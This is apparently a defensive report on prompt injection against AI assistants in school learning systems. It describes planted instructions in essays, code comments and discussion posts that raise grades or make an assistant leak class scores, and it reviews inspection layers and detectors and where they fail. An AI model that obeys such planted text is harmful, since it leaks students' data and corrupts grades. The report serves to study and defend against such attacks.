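One critical finding was that the assistant's tools could make unrestricted outbound requests, and these could include sensitive information from the session. Another was that ordinary users could edit instructions to which the assistant gave high priority. Among the findings rated high, content in responses from external services influenced the chat, an email tool created a risk of phishing and impersonation, and personal documents appeared in a shared knowledge base. The assistant's tools also attempted calls to the LMS's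 API. (The finding is that they attempted the calls, which doesn't mean that any succeeded.)

Together, these findings closely match Willison's three conditions. The assistant had access to private data because the system automatically added user information to sessions and the knowledge base held personal documents. It took in outside text through fetched documents and external responses, and it could send data out through outbound requests. The assessor also attributes the danger to the combination and considers each flaw fixable by itself.

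The assessor published the summary on GitHub as a portfolio piece, but withheld the 24-page report, the screenshots and the name of the organization. This is a responsible way to handle flaws that may still be unfixed, but readers can't verify the findings or the severity ratings, or tell which product they concern.

Several of the findings also concern what users could do in their own sessions, which makes them closer to direct injection or poor configuration. The influence of external responses on the chat is closest to indirect injection, but even there the assessor's public account includes no case in which one person's text took over another person's assistant. The account is useful evidence that an assistant in an LMS can have all the necessary weaknesses at once, but much weaker evidence of how often assistants do.

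### Steered grades

Grading is the easiest task for a planted instruction to influence, because the assistant has to read the student's text closely and the attacker wants only a different score. The assistant makes no unusual tool call. It scores the work and, if it has a tool such as canvas-mcp's `bulk_grade_submissions`, enters the score as the instructor asked.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of about the simplest attack possible. They took a random sample of 100 ninth-grade essays from a national trial exam in Estonia and added one sentence to each, claiming to override the grading instructions and demanding full marks. GPT-4.1 then scored the essays on nine criteria, for up to 27 points in total. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points. Every essay gained at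 least 2 points, and one gained 16.

That is a large effect, because GPT-4.1's ordinary scores for the full set of ninth-grade essays averaged nearly 18, leaving only about 9 points to gain. But Karjus and colleagues don't present the test as systematic. They used one model and one sentence, and their prompt had no protection against injection. They also expect that a human reviewing the essays would catch most attempts.

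In a broader experiment, described in *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. They had five models grade the answers with and without added text. They assumed the attacker was a student who hands in one answer, sees only the final score and knows nothing about the model or the rubric, so the same added text had to work on every question.

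The attacks used three methods. The first used handwritten instructions, such as a request to ignore the rubric. In the second, another model wrote an instruction and repeatedly revised it based on the scores it produced. The third gave the grading model 32 made-up examples of graded answers, each with full marks regardless of quality, so that the grader would continue the pattern without being given a command.

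Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the added text raises the score. On average, 56.9% of attacks succeeded. The made-up examples worked best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the other two methods more than 90% of the time but was vulnerable to the examples. The two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, were generally easier to steer than the commercial ones.

This definition counts even the smallest possible rise as a success, so a grader that sometimes gives the same answer different scores would produce some successes by chance. But chance can't plausibly explain the size of Gemini 3 Flash's score increases. Even after the experimenters added a warning about planted instructions to the grading prompt, the handwritten attacks raised its scores by an average of 32% of the scale.

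The warnings helped somewhat and changed normal grades by less than 1%. A separate model that screened each answer before grading helped more, but the made-up examples still succeeded in roughly 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the grader. Those figures assume that the school can restore the original score of every answer the screening model catches, which in practice would require someone to remove the planted text or grade the answer by hand.

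Students who submit code can put instructions in the comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the program. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) adapted more than 20 known attack strategies to programming assignments and tested six models on altered versions of incorrect solutions, with a dataset of about 25,000 submissions. The most effective strategy, which asked the model to play a lenient grader, succeeded about 88% of the time on average and 97.5% with GPT-4.1 mini. Most strategies succeeded far less often, and average success rates across all of them ranged from 24% for a small Gemma 3 model to 66% for Llama 3.1.

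Sahoo and colleagues define success as a score more than 15% above what the rubric justifies. A model that already grades bad code generously could pass this threshold without the attack, so their figures may overstate the planted text's effect. *GradingAttack* (2026) found that attacks written as ordinary prompts succeed more often than attacks that alter individual tokens, although the token attacks are better disguised. Li and colleagues object that it measures success by the drop in grading accuracy, whereas a student wants a higher score. Because these studies use three definitions of success, their percentages can't be ranked together.

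Newer and larger models may be much harder to steer. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Science Report 5*, examined the effects of prompt injection on grading at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. gentic.news' *Frontier AI Models Resist Prompt Injection Attacks in Grading, New Study Finds*, apparently a summary of the same study, reports that hidden instructions in CVs, cover letters and academic papers influenced older and smaller models, while most leading models resisted them. A secondhand summary is weak evidence, but this one fits the pattern in Li and colleagues' results. A school that saves money by grading thousands of short answers with a small model could still be vulnerable.

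In Li and colleagues' experiment, the added text was part of the typed answer, so an instructor who looked at the answer would see it, and thirty-two fake examples would be hard to miss. A PDF can hide such text, but hidden text doesn't always reach the AI grader. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested whether tiny white text in the conclusions of papers rejected by a machine-learning conference would influence AI reviewers. One review system had an input limit that usually cut off the conclusion, so the experimenters had to add the planted text directly to that model's input. Text hidden at the end of a long essay could be cut off in the same way.

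Academics have tried the same thing outside the laboratory. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Nikkei Asia journalists found 17 preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Columbia University and the National University of Singapore, according to Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. This shows that people attempt such injections when a good evaluation matters to them, but not that any reviewer's model followed the instructions.

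### Confirmed cases in schools

General searches on hidden text in schoolwork found no confirmed case of someone hijacking an LMS-connected assistant through an instruction planted in course content. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because such searches could easily miss an incident that the press described in other terms. A school might also miss an incident. In the discussion example, the instructor would have had to look through the tool calls or the sent messages to discover it.

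The nearest case is a midterm at Alcorn State University, where the instructor, Jason Gibson, planted the instruction himself. He hid it in an online discussion question, according to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026). The Daily Dot's *'Madagascar Has Nothing to Do With the Industrial Revolution'* reports his claim that 32 of his 35 students failed part of the exam after submitting answers with an irrelevant word that the hidden text had asked for. The Daily Dot has not verified the number, which comes from Gibson's own video. If it is right, one hidden sentence steered the chatbots of nearly the whole class. But the students had copied the text into those chatbots themselves, and no assistant took any action in the LMS.

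## The path of a tool result through an inspection layer

In the discussion example, Student A's planted instruction reached the model in the result of the second tool call. An inspection layer would have examined that result before the client added it to the conversation, and might have changed it, replaced it or held it back.

### Why the check comes before the model reads anything

Tool results stay in the conversation and can affect later steps, so a check at the end of the task would have found the instruction only after the assistant had sent Student A the scores. Deleting the post halfway through might not have helped either, because the model could already have copied the instruction into a plan or a draft.

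A planted instruction can also stay in the conversation much longer before it takes effect. Matsuzaki warns in *Securing AI agents* that attackers can split an instruction across several documents or write it to take effect only after several turns. Some agents also store a memory for later use, and Unit 42, a security research group, built a travel chatbot to demonstrate that an indirect injection could manipulate that memory. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the organization has already vetted the tool.

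### From raw result to decision

The pseudocode below follows one result through the layer. Real products leave out some of these steps or put them in a different order.

```
inspect(result, tool, request):
    try, within a time limit:
        pieces = []
        for each text field in parse(result):
            text, warnings = normalize(field)
            add split(text) to pieces, with field, author and warnings
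        for each piece in pieces:
            piece.score = detector(piece, request if available)
        overall = combine(scores of all pieces)
        decision = decide(overall, pieces, tool)
    if the check fails or the time runs out:
        decision = failure_policy
    log(tool, scores, decision)
    return the version of the result that the decision allows
```

The layer parses the result first because an MCP result can contain several types of content. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 version of the specification, lists text, images, audio, links with names and descriptions, and whole embedded files. A tool that returns structured data should also repeat it as plain text, so a layer that removes a passage from one copy has to remove it from the other. The layer also has to read error messages, because the specification encourages clients to give them to the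 model so that it can correct a failed tool call.

Extracting every text field from a tool result is difficult. Pydantic's *Prompt Injection Defender* describes an add-on for an agent framework that, by default, looks for known patterns in common text fields. Developers have to switch on a separate classifier to cover fields with unfamiliar names. Even then, the add-on skips field names, the contents of images and documents, and the messages a tool raises to report a failure or make the model try again. It would examine the text of a student's PDF attachment only if another tool had already extracted it.

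A valid structure doesn't make the text inside it safe. Amte points out in *Tool Output Firewall* that a result can match its expected format and still contain an instruction in a description field.

Normalizing turns different ways of writing the same text into one form. HTML can represent a letter by a numeric code, and a detector that searches for certain words may miss them unless the layer decodes the text first. The layer also has to look for invisible Unicode characters, which it can delete or reveal. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes mcp-context-protector, a wrapper for MCP servers that substitutes visible placeholders for the control characters that can hide text in a terminal. Deleting every invisible character would damage some legitimate text, since Persian spelling and many emoji depend on a few of them. The layer should pass the normalized text to the model,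 so that the model receives the same version the detector checked.

Comparing the visible text with the extracted text takes more work, because the layer has to render the page or PDF to determine which words a reader would see. This comparison would have found the hidden algebra problem in Howard's quiz. But a mismatch is only a warning, and a layer that deleted everything a reader can't see would also remove the alt text that a blind user's assistant may need.

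Long text needs splitting because many detectors accept only a limited amount at once, and a short instruction can be hard to detect in a long document. The pieces should overlap. If each piece has 1,000 characters and shares 200 with the next one, any passage of up to 200 characters will appear whole in at least one piece. A text of 20,000 characters then makes 25 pieces. For a discussion, it makes more sense to split by post and divide only long posts, so that each score belongs to one author.

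The detector gives each piece a confidence score, and the layer combines the scores. Averaging works poorly because it can hide a single high score. If Student A's post scores 0.95 and the other 23 posts score 0.05 each, the average is less than 0.09, which looks harmless. Taking the highest score preserves the 0.95, but every extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag something in about 21% of harmless discussions with 24 posts. Neither method catches an instruction spread over several innocent-looking posts, so the layer might also score the discussion as a whole.

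The last step is logging. The NSA wants logs to include the exact parameters of each call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result, which is a short code computed from the text. Hashes suit schools because they let an investigator confirm which text the layer examined without the log becoming a second archive of student posts and grades.

### What each decision does to the task

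When the detector has scored Student A's post, the layer has five main options.

| Decision | What the model receives | What happens to the summary and reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | All 24 posts, unchanged | The task goes ahead, and the planted instruction may take effect |
| Pass with a label | All 24 posts, marked as data | The task goes ahead, and the model may be less likely to obey the instruction |
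| Remove a passage | All 24 posts, with a notice in place of Student A's last lines | The task goes ahead, and Student A's comment on the reading is still in the summary |
| Withhold and explain | A notice instead of the result | The assistant can't summarize the discussion and doesn't know who has posted |
| Hold for a person | Nothing until somebody reviews the result | The task waits |

Removing the passage works best in this example. The assistant gets what it needs from all 24 students, and calls 4 and 6 probably never happen. But the layer has to find where the planted text begins and ends, which is easy when Student A has added it after a comment and hard when the two are mixed. The layer also has to distinguish attacks from harmless instructions. Amte gives the example of a database record with an instruction to ignore an error and try again, and a student might just as harmlessly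 write "please ignore my last post." With graded work, removal would leave the assistant grading something other than what the student handed in, so holding the submission for the instructor seems better.

Withholding can remove much more than the planted text. When Pydantic's add-on blocks any part of a result, it withholds the whole result. If the 24 posts arrive together, one flagged post therefore means the instructor loses the other 23 too, and any student could stop the summary by posting something that sets off the detector. Without the posts, the assistant also can't work out which six students haven't written one and need reminders. A layer that withheld only Student A's post, and told the model that the student had posted something, would avoid both problems.

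A notice that quoted the planted text to explain the decision would still deliver that text to the model. Arcjet's *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection* has a good rule that text the model is supposed to trust must never contain text from outside. If students can edit their display names in an LMS, this rules out even "We removed a post by" followed by the name. Pydantic's notice can include the tool's name and the level of risk, while the details go into metadata that the application can read but the model can't.

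Some layers present the notice to the model as an error, and others don't. The sample code in AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* marks a blocked result as an error. Matsuzaki's sample marks it as a success and replaces the content with a notice. Models often retry after an error, so an assistant might fetch the same post through a different tool. This does no harm if the layer also covers that tool. Both AWS's code and Pydantic's add-on let developers limit inspection to named tools, which saves time but can leave the other tool uninspected.

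A label keeps the whole task intact, and canvas-mcp already labels text from Canvas as data. Amte's sample code shows how easily a system can label results without deciding what to do with suspicious ones. The code searches each result for suspicious phrases, but it puts all results of normal length in the same wrapper, so for those results the detection doesn't change what the model receives. It wraps results it has shortened only if it also finds a suspicious phrase. The sample also has a setting for blocked results but never assigns it. Amte recommends a new random marker for each request, because planted text that contained a fixed end marker could make the data appear to stop early, but the sample uses fixed markers.

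The most cautious choice is to hold a result until a person has reviewed it, and the mcp-context-protector wrapper can quarantine responses this way. An instructor at the keyboard can probably judge Student A's last lines in a few seconds. But if the assistant runs overnight, the reminders won't go out until morning. An instructor who has to approve dozens of harmless posts a week may also stop reading them carefully.

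### Where the layer runs

The same sentence can be a legitimate part of one task and an attack on another. Suppose a course page tells its reader to message every student who missed the lab. The assistant should send the messages if the instructor asked it to work through the checklist on that page, but not if the instructor only asked for a summary. A detector needs the instructor's request to tell these cases apart, and whether it has that request depends mostly on where the inspection layer runs.

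A layer in the MCP server normally doesn't have the user's request, because the client sends the server only the tool call, not the conversation. The server does have the original material, including the raw HTML, each post's author and often the author's role. This makes it the best place to compare visible and extracted text, before a tool such as canvas-mcp's `get_page_details` discards the styling. The server can also keep its own text separate from text written by others. Arcjet's server puts outside text in a field called `untrustedData`, and its developers test this by planting hostile text in realistic places and checking that it never appears in a trusted field. They don't claim that the separation makes the model safe.

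Arcjet's article also includes sample code for its commercial scanner, but the sample is unsuitable for inspecting tool results because it scans the query before a web search and returns the results unscanned. Equivalent code in an LMS would scan the instructor's search terms but not the posts.

A gateway or wrapper sits between the client and the server and can cover many servers at once, including ones whose code the school can't change. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) points out that a wrapper using the same protocol works with any MCP application without modification. A gateway or wrapper has the tool calls and results, but it too usually lacks the request. A school could put a gateway in front of a shared copy of canvas-mcp, but this wouldn't cover an instructor who runs the server on a laptop. The NSA calls MCP-aware security proxies limited and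 still maturing, and advises caution when using them around sensitive data.

The assistant's own code has the user's request, the earlier tool calls and the result. Matsuzaki, writing for Datadog, which sells a product that runs checks there, compared two set-ups using an instruction planted in a GitHub issue. The user had asked only for a summary, but the instruction told the agent to fetch a dummy password with another tool. In the first set-up, Amazon managed the agent's loop, and the developer could add checks only to the function that carried out each tool call. That function received the current call but nothing about what the user wanted. The check there detected the password when the tool returned it, but Matsuzaki reports no detection of the planted instruction. In the second set-up, the developer's own code ran the loop and had the whole conversation. Datadog's product flagged the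 issue text, the unnecessary call for the password, the password itself and the final answer.

This was a demonstration of one attack by a company with a product to sell, and the two set-ups used different detectors, so it doesn't measure how much the placement contributed. But the limit on what the function receives is part of the design, and a better detector wouldn't remove it. A check that has access to the request may still not use it. For example, AWS's sample code runs inside the assistant but passes only the text of the result to the detector. An instructor who uses a finished product such as Claude Desktop also can't add code to it.

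The model provider also receives the whole conversation, and only it can inspect the results of tools it runs itself, such as a built-in web search. Pydantic's add-on can't check those results because they never pass through the client. But other software processes the text before the provider gets it, and may remove the styling that would reveal hidden words. A school usually has little control over what a provider checks.

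Any inspection layer that calls an outside service sends it student writing, and a check that uses the instructor's request also sends part of the instructor's conversation. A classifier that runs locally, such as the optional one in Pydantic's add-on, avoids this.

### What MCP asks of servers and clients

Under the MCP specification, servers "MUST" sanitize tool outputs, while clients "SHOULD" validate results before passing them to the model, set time limits for tool calls and keep logs. "Must" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a strong recommendation that a developer may have reason to ignore. Model Context Protocol (2025), the version from the previous November, lists the same duties.

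The specification doesn't explain how to sanitize a forum post. Arcjet's developers wrote, "'Sanitize' is doing a lot of work there!" A server could meet most readings of this requirement by cleaning the HTML and still return Student A's post word for word.

The protocol does not check whether anyone takes these measures. The NSA quotes MCP's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." A school that knows an assistant supports MCP therefore still knows very little about whether anything inspects the results.

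### What Amazon Bedrock inspects

A company that builds an agent on a managed platform can use the platform's checks, but those checks don't necessarily cover tool results. Amazon Bedrock is a useful example because its documentation is detailed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls Bedrock's configurable filters guardrails.

The simplest option is to attach a guardrail to an agent. AWS's *Implement safeguards for your application by associating a guardrail with your agent* describes this as a way to protect user messages and model responses. An older AWS article, *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, says that Bedrock Agents applies the guardrail to the user's input and the final answer, but not to tool inputs or outputs. To check those, a developer has to call the guardrail from the function behind the tool.

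Agents built with Strands, a development kit from AWS, can run a guardrail before and after every tool call. The sample code for this submits tool results to the guardrail as "output", which may be a flaw, because AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts and lists only input settings for the prompt attack filter in its API. Redpanda, whose product uses these guardrails, also documents the filter as input only. A developer who copies the sample may therefore get a check for harmful or private content but not for planted instructions. Submitting the results as "input" would probably fix this, and a test with a harmless planted instruction would show whether it does.

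Since June 2026, AWS has also offered a check at a gateway. It announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) that guardrails could evaluate the outputs of every authorized action, outside the agent's code. The gateway covers only the traffic that goes through it. Its rules can also depend on who is calling and what the agent did earlier in the session, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. That history could reveal an odd sequence of calls, but it is not the same as the instructor's request. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* explains that developers can add their own code before or after each call, and the normalizing step could go there.

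Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested an output rule at the gateway that withheld any response containing an email address. The rule worked, but it acts only after the agent has completed the action. That is early enough for a tool that reads posts, but not for one that sends messages, because the message has already been sent. Jinno did not test the rule on a planted instruction.

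IgniteAI Agent runs on Bedrock. AWS's documentation describes the features that customers can turn on, but not which ones Instructure has chosen. A school would have to ask Instructure whether anything checks discussion posts before the Agent's model reads them.

### Delay and failure

In Matsuzaki's test, each inspection check took about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds, and the six checks for one request added more than ten seconds. The discussion example has six tool calls, so checking only their results, at roughly 1.5 seconds each, would add about nine seconds if the calls ran one after another. That delay is tolerable for a weekly summary but annoying for a quick question about a due date. The layer can save time by scoring pieces in parallel, and AWS recommends combining the slower AI-based checks with fast fixed rules.

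Size limits also save time, but they leave part of a long result uninspected. OpenGuard's *llm_tool_inspection* describes a check in which a language model inspects tool definitions, calls and results. By default, the inspector receives at most 8,000 characters of tool data. If the posts in the example averaged 900 characters, the inspector would receive fewer than nine of the 24 and couldn't flag anything in the rest. Amte's sample has the same limit but cuts the result itself, so the assistant's model never reads uninspected text. The assistant might then conclude that the students whose posts were cut hadn't posted, and send them all reminders.

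The check itself can fail, perhaps because a service is down or a file won't parse. A layer that fails open then lets the result through, and one that fails closed withholds it. By default, OpenGuard blocks a result that breaks the rules but allows one through if the inspection fails. Pydantic's add-on is more permissive in ordinary use, because it reports what it finds but passes the result on unchanged until a developer turns on blocking. Starting this way is sensible because a school can first find out how many harmless posts the detector flags. Jinno recommends the same for the AWS gateway, which has a mode that only logs.

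Jinno discovered by accident that the AWS gateway fails closed. When a rule covering two targets couldn't be evaluated for one of them, the gateway refused every request to that target, including harmless ones. If the check fails in Matsuzaki's sample for Bedrock, the code withholds the text in blocking mode and passes it in detection-only mode.

Failing open is riskier than the rate of accidental failures suggests, because an attacker may be able to cause a failure. A student controls the length and format of a submission, and if unusual files make the check time out, the layer will let through the files that most need inspecting. Failing closed lets the same student block the instructor's assistant, but that is a visible nuisance. Failing closed seems the better default for an assistant that can message students or change grades. A read-only assistant could reasonably fail open if it tells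 the instructor that the text is unchecked.

An inspection layer's failure is hardest to notice when it produces no error. Trend Micro's *guardrails associated with active agents* describes a Bedrock agent whose settings still name a deleted guardrail. The agent has lost its filtering, but an auditor who checks only the settings will count it as protected. An administrator can catch this by checking in Bedrock that the guardrail still exists, or by periodically planting a harmless instruction in a test course and confirming that the layer still flags it.

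## How detectors judge a tool result

After an inspection layer has cleaned a tool result and split it into pieces, a detector scores each piece. Some detectors receive only the text, some also receive the user's request, and a few use signals from inside the model as it reads. These differences matter a great deal in schools because harmless text there is full of instructions.

### Instructions as ordinary course content

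An assistant connected to an LMS routinely reads instructions, including assignments, rubrics, lab sheets and many announcements. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a professor's homework instructions in an email as an example of a false alarm. A detector that looks only for text resembling an instruction will flag them, even though the model is not going to do the homework.

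To tell a harmless instruction from a planted one, a detector has to determine who the instruction is meant for and whether the user's request covers it.

| Text in the tool result | What the user asked for | Whom the text addresses | Does the request cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assignment page that sets a limit of 800 words | Help planning the assignment | Students | Yes, the plan should respect the limit |
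| A checklist that includes messaging everyone who missed the lab | Work through the checklist | Whoever runs the lab | Yes |
| The same checklist | A summary of the page | Whoever runs the lab | No, the assistant should only report the step |
| Student A's request for the class's scores | A summary of the discussion, and reminders | The assistant | No |

Neither test is enough on its own. A visible notice that tells chatbots how much help to give with an assignment is addressed to the assistant, which should probably respect it. The hidden algebra problem in Howard's quiz wasn't addressed to an AI, and it fitted the user's request for a complete answer sheet.

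Kang and colleagues treat any instruction from an untrusted source as malicious. They accept that some tasks require following such instructions, like completing the to-do items in an email, but argue that this is secure only if the user marks the source as trusted. A student could reasonably do that with an assignment page that only the instructor can edit. It works less well for a discussion, because the instructor's question and the classmates' replies may arrive in the same tool result.

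### Pattern rules

The simplest detectors compare a text with a list of known attack phrases. These are usually written as regular expressions, a notation that lets one rule match many variations of a phrase. The result is either a match or a preset score. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many AI models, describes a detector of this kind in *Prompt Injection Detection*. The detector is free and adds very little delay, because OpenRouter checks the patterns itself before forwarding the request.

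interactive-inc's *Prompt Injection* documents a set of rules for MCP tools, with a range of scores for each type of phrase. Phrases that people use to make a model drop its rules score between 0.7 and 0.9. References to decoding text score 0.5, and role-play wording scores between 0.3 and 0.5. These numbers are the developer's ratings of the phrases and don't measure how often such a phrase turns out to be an attack.

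The developer sets the threshold, and the documentation gives 0.5 as a strict example and 0.9 as a lenient one. At 0.5, the rules might block a history assignment in which students pretend to be delegates at the Congress of Vienna, or a computing exercise on decoding base64, a common way of storing data as text. At 0.9, both exercises would get through, along with many real attacks.

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) point out in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that pattern rules can recognize only what is already on their list. Student A presented the request for scores as part of a course procedure, which needn't involve any phrase on the list. But students in a computer security course who quote well-known attacks in a discussion would set off the rules every week.

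A pattern detector may also skip tool results. Helicone's *Prompt Injection*, a copy of OpenRouter's documentation, lists several kinds of content that reach the model unscanned, including tool results in the format that Anthropic's models use. A school that turned on the detector could wrongly believe it was scanning forum posts.

### Trained text classifiers

A classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of injected and harmless text. It takes a passage and returns the probability that the passage contains an injection. Because it learns from examples, it can recognize wording that nobody has listed. It doesn't normally receive the user's request.

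Mend's *Prompt Injection* describes a classifier that runs entirely on the user's device, so no student writing leaves it. The classifier counts a text as a hit at a probability of 0.6 or more, but by default a hit doesn't stop anything. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured delays of less than 10 milliseconds for two classifiers.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues compared ten existing detectors with their own, using instructions planted in text for seven language tasks, such as correcting grammar and detecting spam. Protect AI's classifier, which uses the small model DeBERTa, flagged only 0.6% of harmless texts but missed more than 99% of the simplest attacks. Meta's PromptGuard missed no attacks but flagged 93% of harmless texts, which makes it useless at that setting.

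InjecGuard did better. It flagged 2.4% of harmless texts and missed only about 1% of attacks that combined several tricks. But it missed 77% of the simplest attacks, in which the attacker just adds an instruction. This is probably because elaborate attacks contain wording that rarely occurs in normal text, while a simple attack is just one more instruction in course text that already has many.

A low false positive rate on one kind of text doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Yu and colleagues tested a version of Protect AI's classifier on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out 97 tasks involving simulated email, files, banking, travel and Slack messages. With no attack present, the model Qwen3-32B completed 84% of the tasks without the classifier and only 37% with it. A drop that large would be very unlikely if the classifier had flagged only 0.6% of harmless tool results.

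prodnull's *Evaluation Results* reports a similar problem in a small open-source project that checks MCP traffic. On 144 tool results from an outside source, its detector caught every attack but also flagged 43% of the harmless results. The developer concludes that attacks look much alike across domains while harmless text varies. These are a developer's figures for the developer's own product, from a small sample, but unflattering self-reported results are fairly credible. A school could learn more from running a classifier on a few hundred of its own old forum posts than from most published false positive rates.

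InjecGuard, since renamed PIGuard, came first in a Mozilla AI comparison of open-source detectors, according to WashU's *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* (2026). Mozilla AI's article, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, warns that most existing guardrails were not built to protect agents' actions.

### LLM judges and OpenAI's Guardrails

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a text or a proposed action and a question about it. Guardrails AI, a company unconnected with the OpenAI product below, offers a judge that scores a prompt from 0 to 1 and by default rejects it if the score is above 0.8. It defines an injection attempt as something "not typical for a human to ask". This test makes sense for messages typed into a chatbot, but it suits forum posts poorly because most of them don't ask the assistant for anything.

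A judge that receives only the text may be no better than a classifier. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a simple judge flagged about 60% of harmless texts, missed up to 48% of attacks depending on the type, and took more than a second per text. A judge that also receives the user's request has more information on which to base its decision.

Guardrails, a developer toolkit that OpenAI launched in October 2025, includes a judge of this sort. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes two checkpoints for every tool call.

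1. Before the tool runs, the judge compares the requested call with the user's goal. If the user has asked about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money to a stranger, the judge should flag the transfer.
2. After the tool runs, the judge compares the returned data with the request. If the weather report arrives with the user's bank balance attached, the judge should flag the result.

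The judge should not flag an action that reasonably serves the user's goal, even if a better one was available. It also should not flag partial answers or refusals. When it flags a tool call or result, OpenAI's agent software by default rejects that item and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. Developers can choose to stop the agent instead, according to OpenAI's guide to the software.

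Since 2025, OpenAI has moved the documentation to a new site, where the current version of *Prompt Injection Detection* lists different output fields and a different test.

| Field | What it contains | Version |
|---|---|---|
| `flagged` | Whether the action is out of line with the user's goal | Both |
| `confidence` | The judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it is out of line | Both |
| `threshold` | The confidence at which the check acts | Both |
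| `user_goal` | What the user wants, drawn from the conversation | Both |
| `action` | The call or result under examination | Both |
| `observation` | A description of what the agent is doing | Both, but now optional |
| `evidence` | The part of the conversation that supports a flag | Current, optional |
| `checked_text` | The original input | 2025 |
| `recent_messages`, `recent_messages_json` | The latest part of the conversation | Current |
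| `token_usage` | The amount of text the judge processed and produced | Current |

The standard configuration of both versions uses a threshold of 0.7, but developers have to enter the value themselves, so it is more OpenAI's suggestion than a built-in setting.

In the discussion example, the assistant fetched the class's scores and sent them to Student A. The judge would probably flag the message to Student A, which has nothing to do with a summary or a reminder. The earlier call for the scores is less clear, because it involves the same students and course, and the judge should tolerate related actions. Before either call, the judge would have examined the 24 posts. The instructor asked for those posts, so the judge would flag them only if it treated Student A's last lines as unrelated data. If Student A had only asked for a flattering mention in the summary, the check before each tool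 call would have found nothing wrong, because that attack needs no unusual call.

False alarms also seem likely, because the judge should flag private data unrelated to the request, and LMS tools often return more than the task needs. For example, an instructor who wants to remind six students gets the whole class list.

#### What OpenAI's tests measured

In 2025, OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work. In half of them, the agent did something it should not have. With the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, the check caught 98.6% of those records and flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

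The positives were mostly unrelated calls, harmful operations and leaked data. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts. That call is easy to spot because bank accounts have nothing to do with scheduling a meeting. The test shows that the judge can spot odd behavior, which is useful, but it doesn't measure how well the judge handles text written to mislead an assistant. An attacker in a course would also be less interested in bank accounts than in grades and messages. Those are closer to what instructors ask about, so a planted call would be harder to distinguish from a legitimate one.

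The results look very different in the current version, which uses 1,046 AgentDojo records (949 positive and 97 harmless) and 537 synthetic positives. The AgentDojo runs include planted instructions, but these all follow one attack template.

| Judge model | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, 2025 | The same measure, current version | Median delay | 95% of checks finish within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
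| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 98.6% | 0% | 1.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 0% | 1.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| gpt-5 | 99.8% | 58.5% | 4.0 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| gpt-5-mini | 99.8% | 0% | 5.9 seconds | 9.0 seconds |

The default judge can catch attacks, even though its recall is 0% when false alarms are limited to 1%. The test has only 97 harmless records, so a single false alarm exceeds that limit, and the threshold has to be high enough to clear them all. For three of the four models, any such threshold would apparently have let all the attacks through as well. The default model does far better if it is allowed a few mistakes. At a recall of 95%, its precision is 99.86%, which means about two false alarms among the 97 harmless records. That is a good result, but two errors in 97 can't establish the real rate, which might be below 1% or as high as 7%. The test's high share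 of positive records, about 94%, also inflates the precision.

The delays are identical in both versions, so OpenAI probably didn't measure them again. The check runs before and after each tool call, so the six calls in the discussion example would need twelve checks. Running those checks one after another would add about 18 seconds at the default model's median speed. The current version can save some of that time by leaving out the judge's written reasons, which reduced the median delay by 40% on average in OpenAI's tests.

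#### When the text influences the judge

Researchers have shown that an LLM judge can be influenced by the text it is judging, as Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025) reported a week after OpenAI's guardrails toolkit launched. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly, but it had already warned developers in 2023 that models used as guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself". In its documentation, OpenAI also makes developers responsible for appropriate safeguards. It still labeled the Python version of the toolkit a preview in March 2026.

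### Asking the model what it intends to do

IntentGuard, by Kang and colleagues, relies on the fact that a planted instruction does harm only if the model acts on it. It has the assistant's own model list the instructions it intends to follow, then traces where each came from. The method works with models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

1. The software starts the model's reasoning with a sentence that commits the model to repeating every instruction it needs to follow, and the model continues with a list. When the model is about to finish reasoning, the software has it revise the list, in case it has changed its mind. A worked example, placed in front of the conversation, shows the model how to do this.
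2. The software looks for the source of each listed instruction. It moves a window half as long as the instruction across the conversation and compares the words. A similarity above 0.7 counts as a match.
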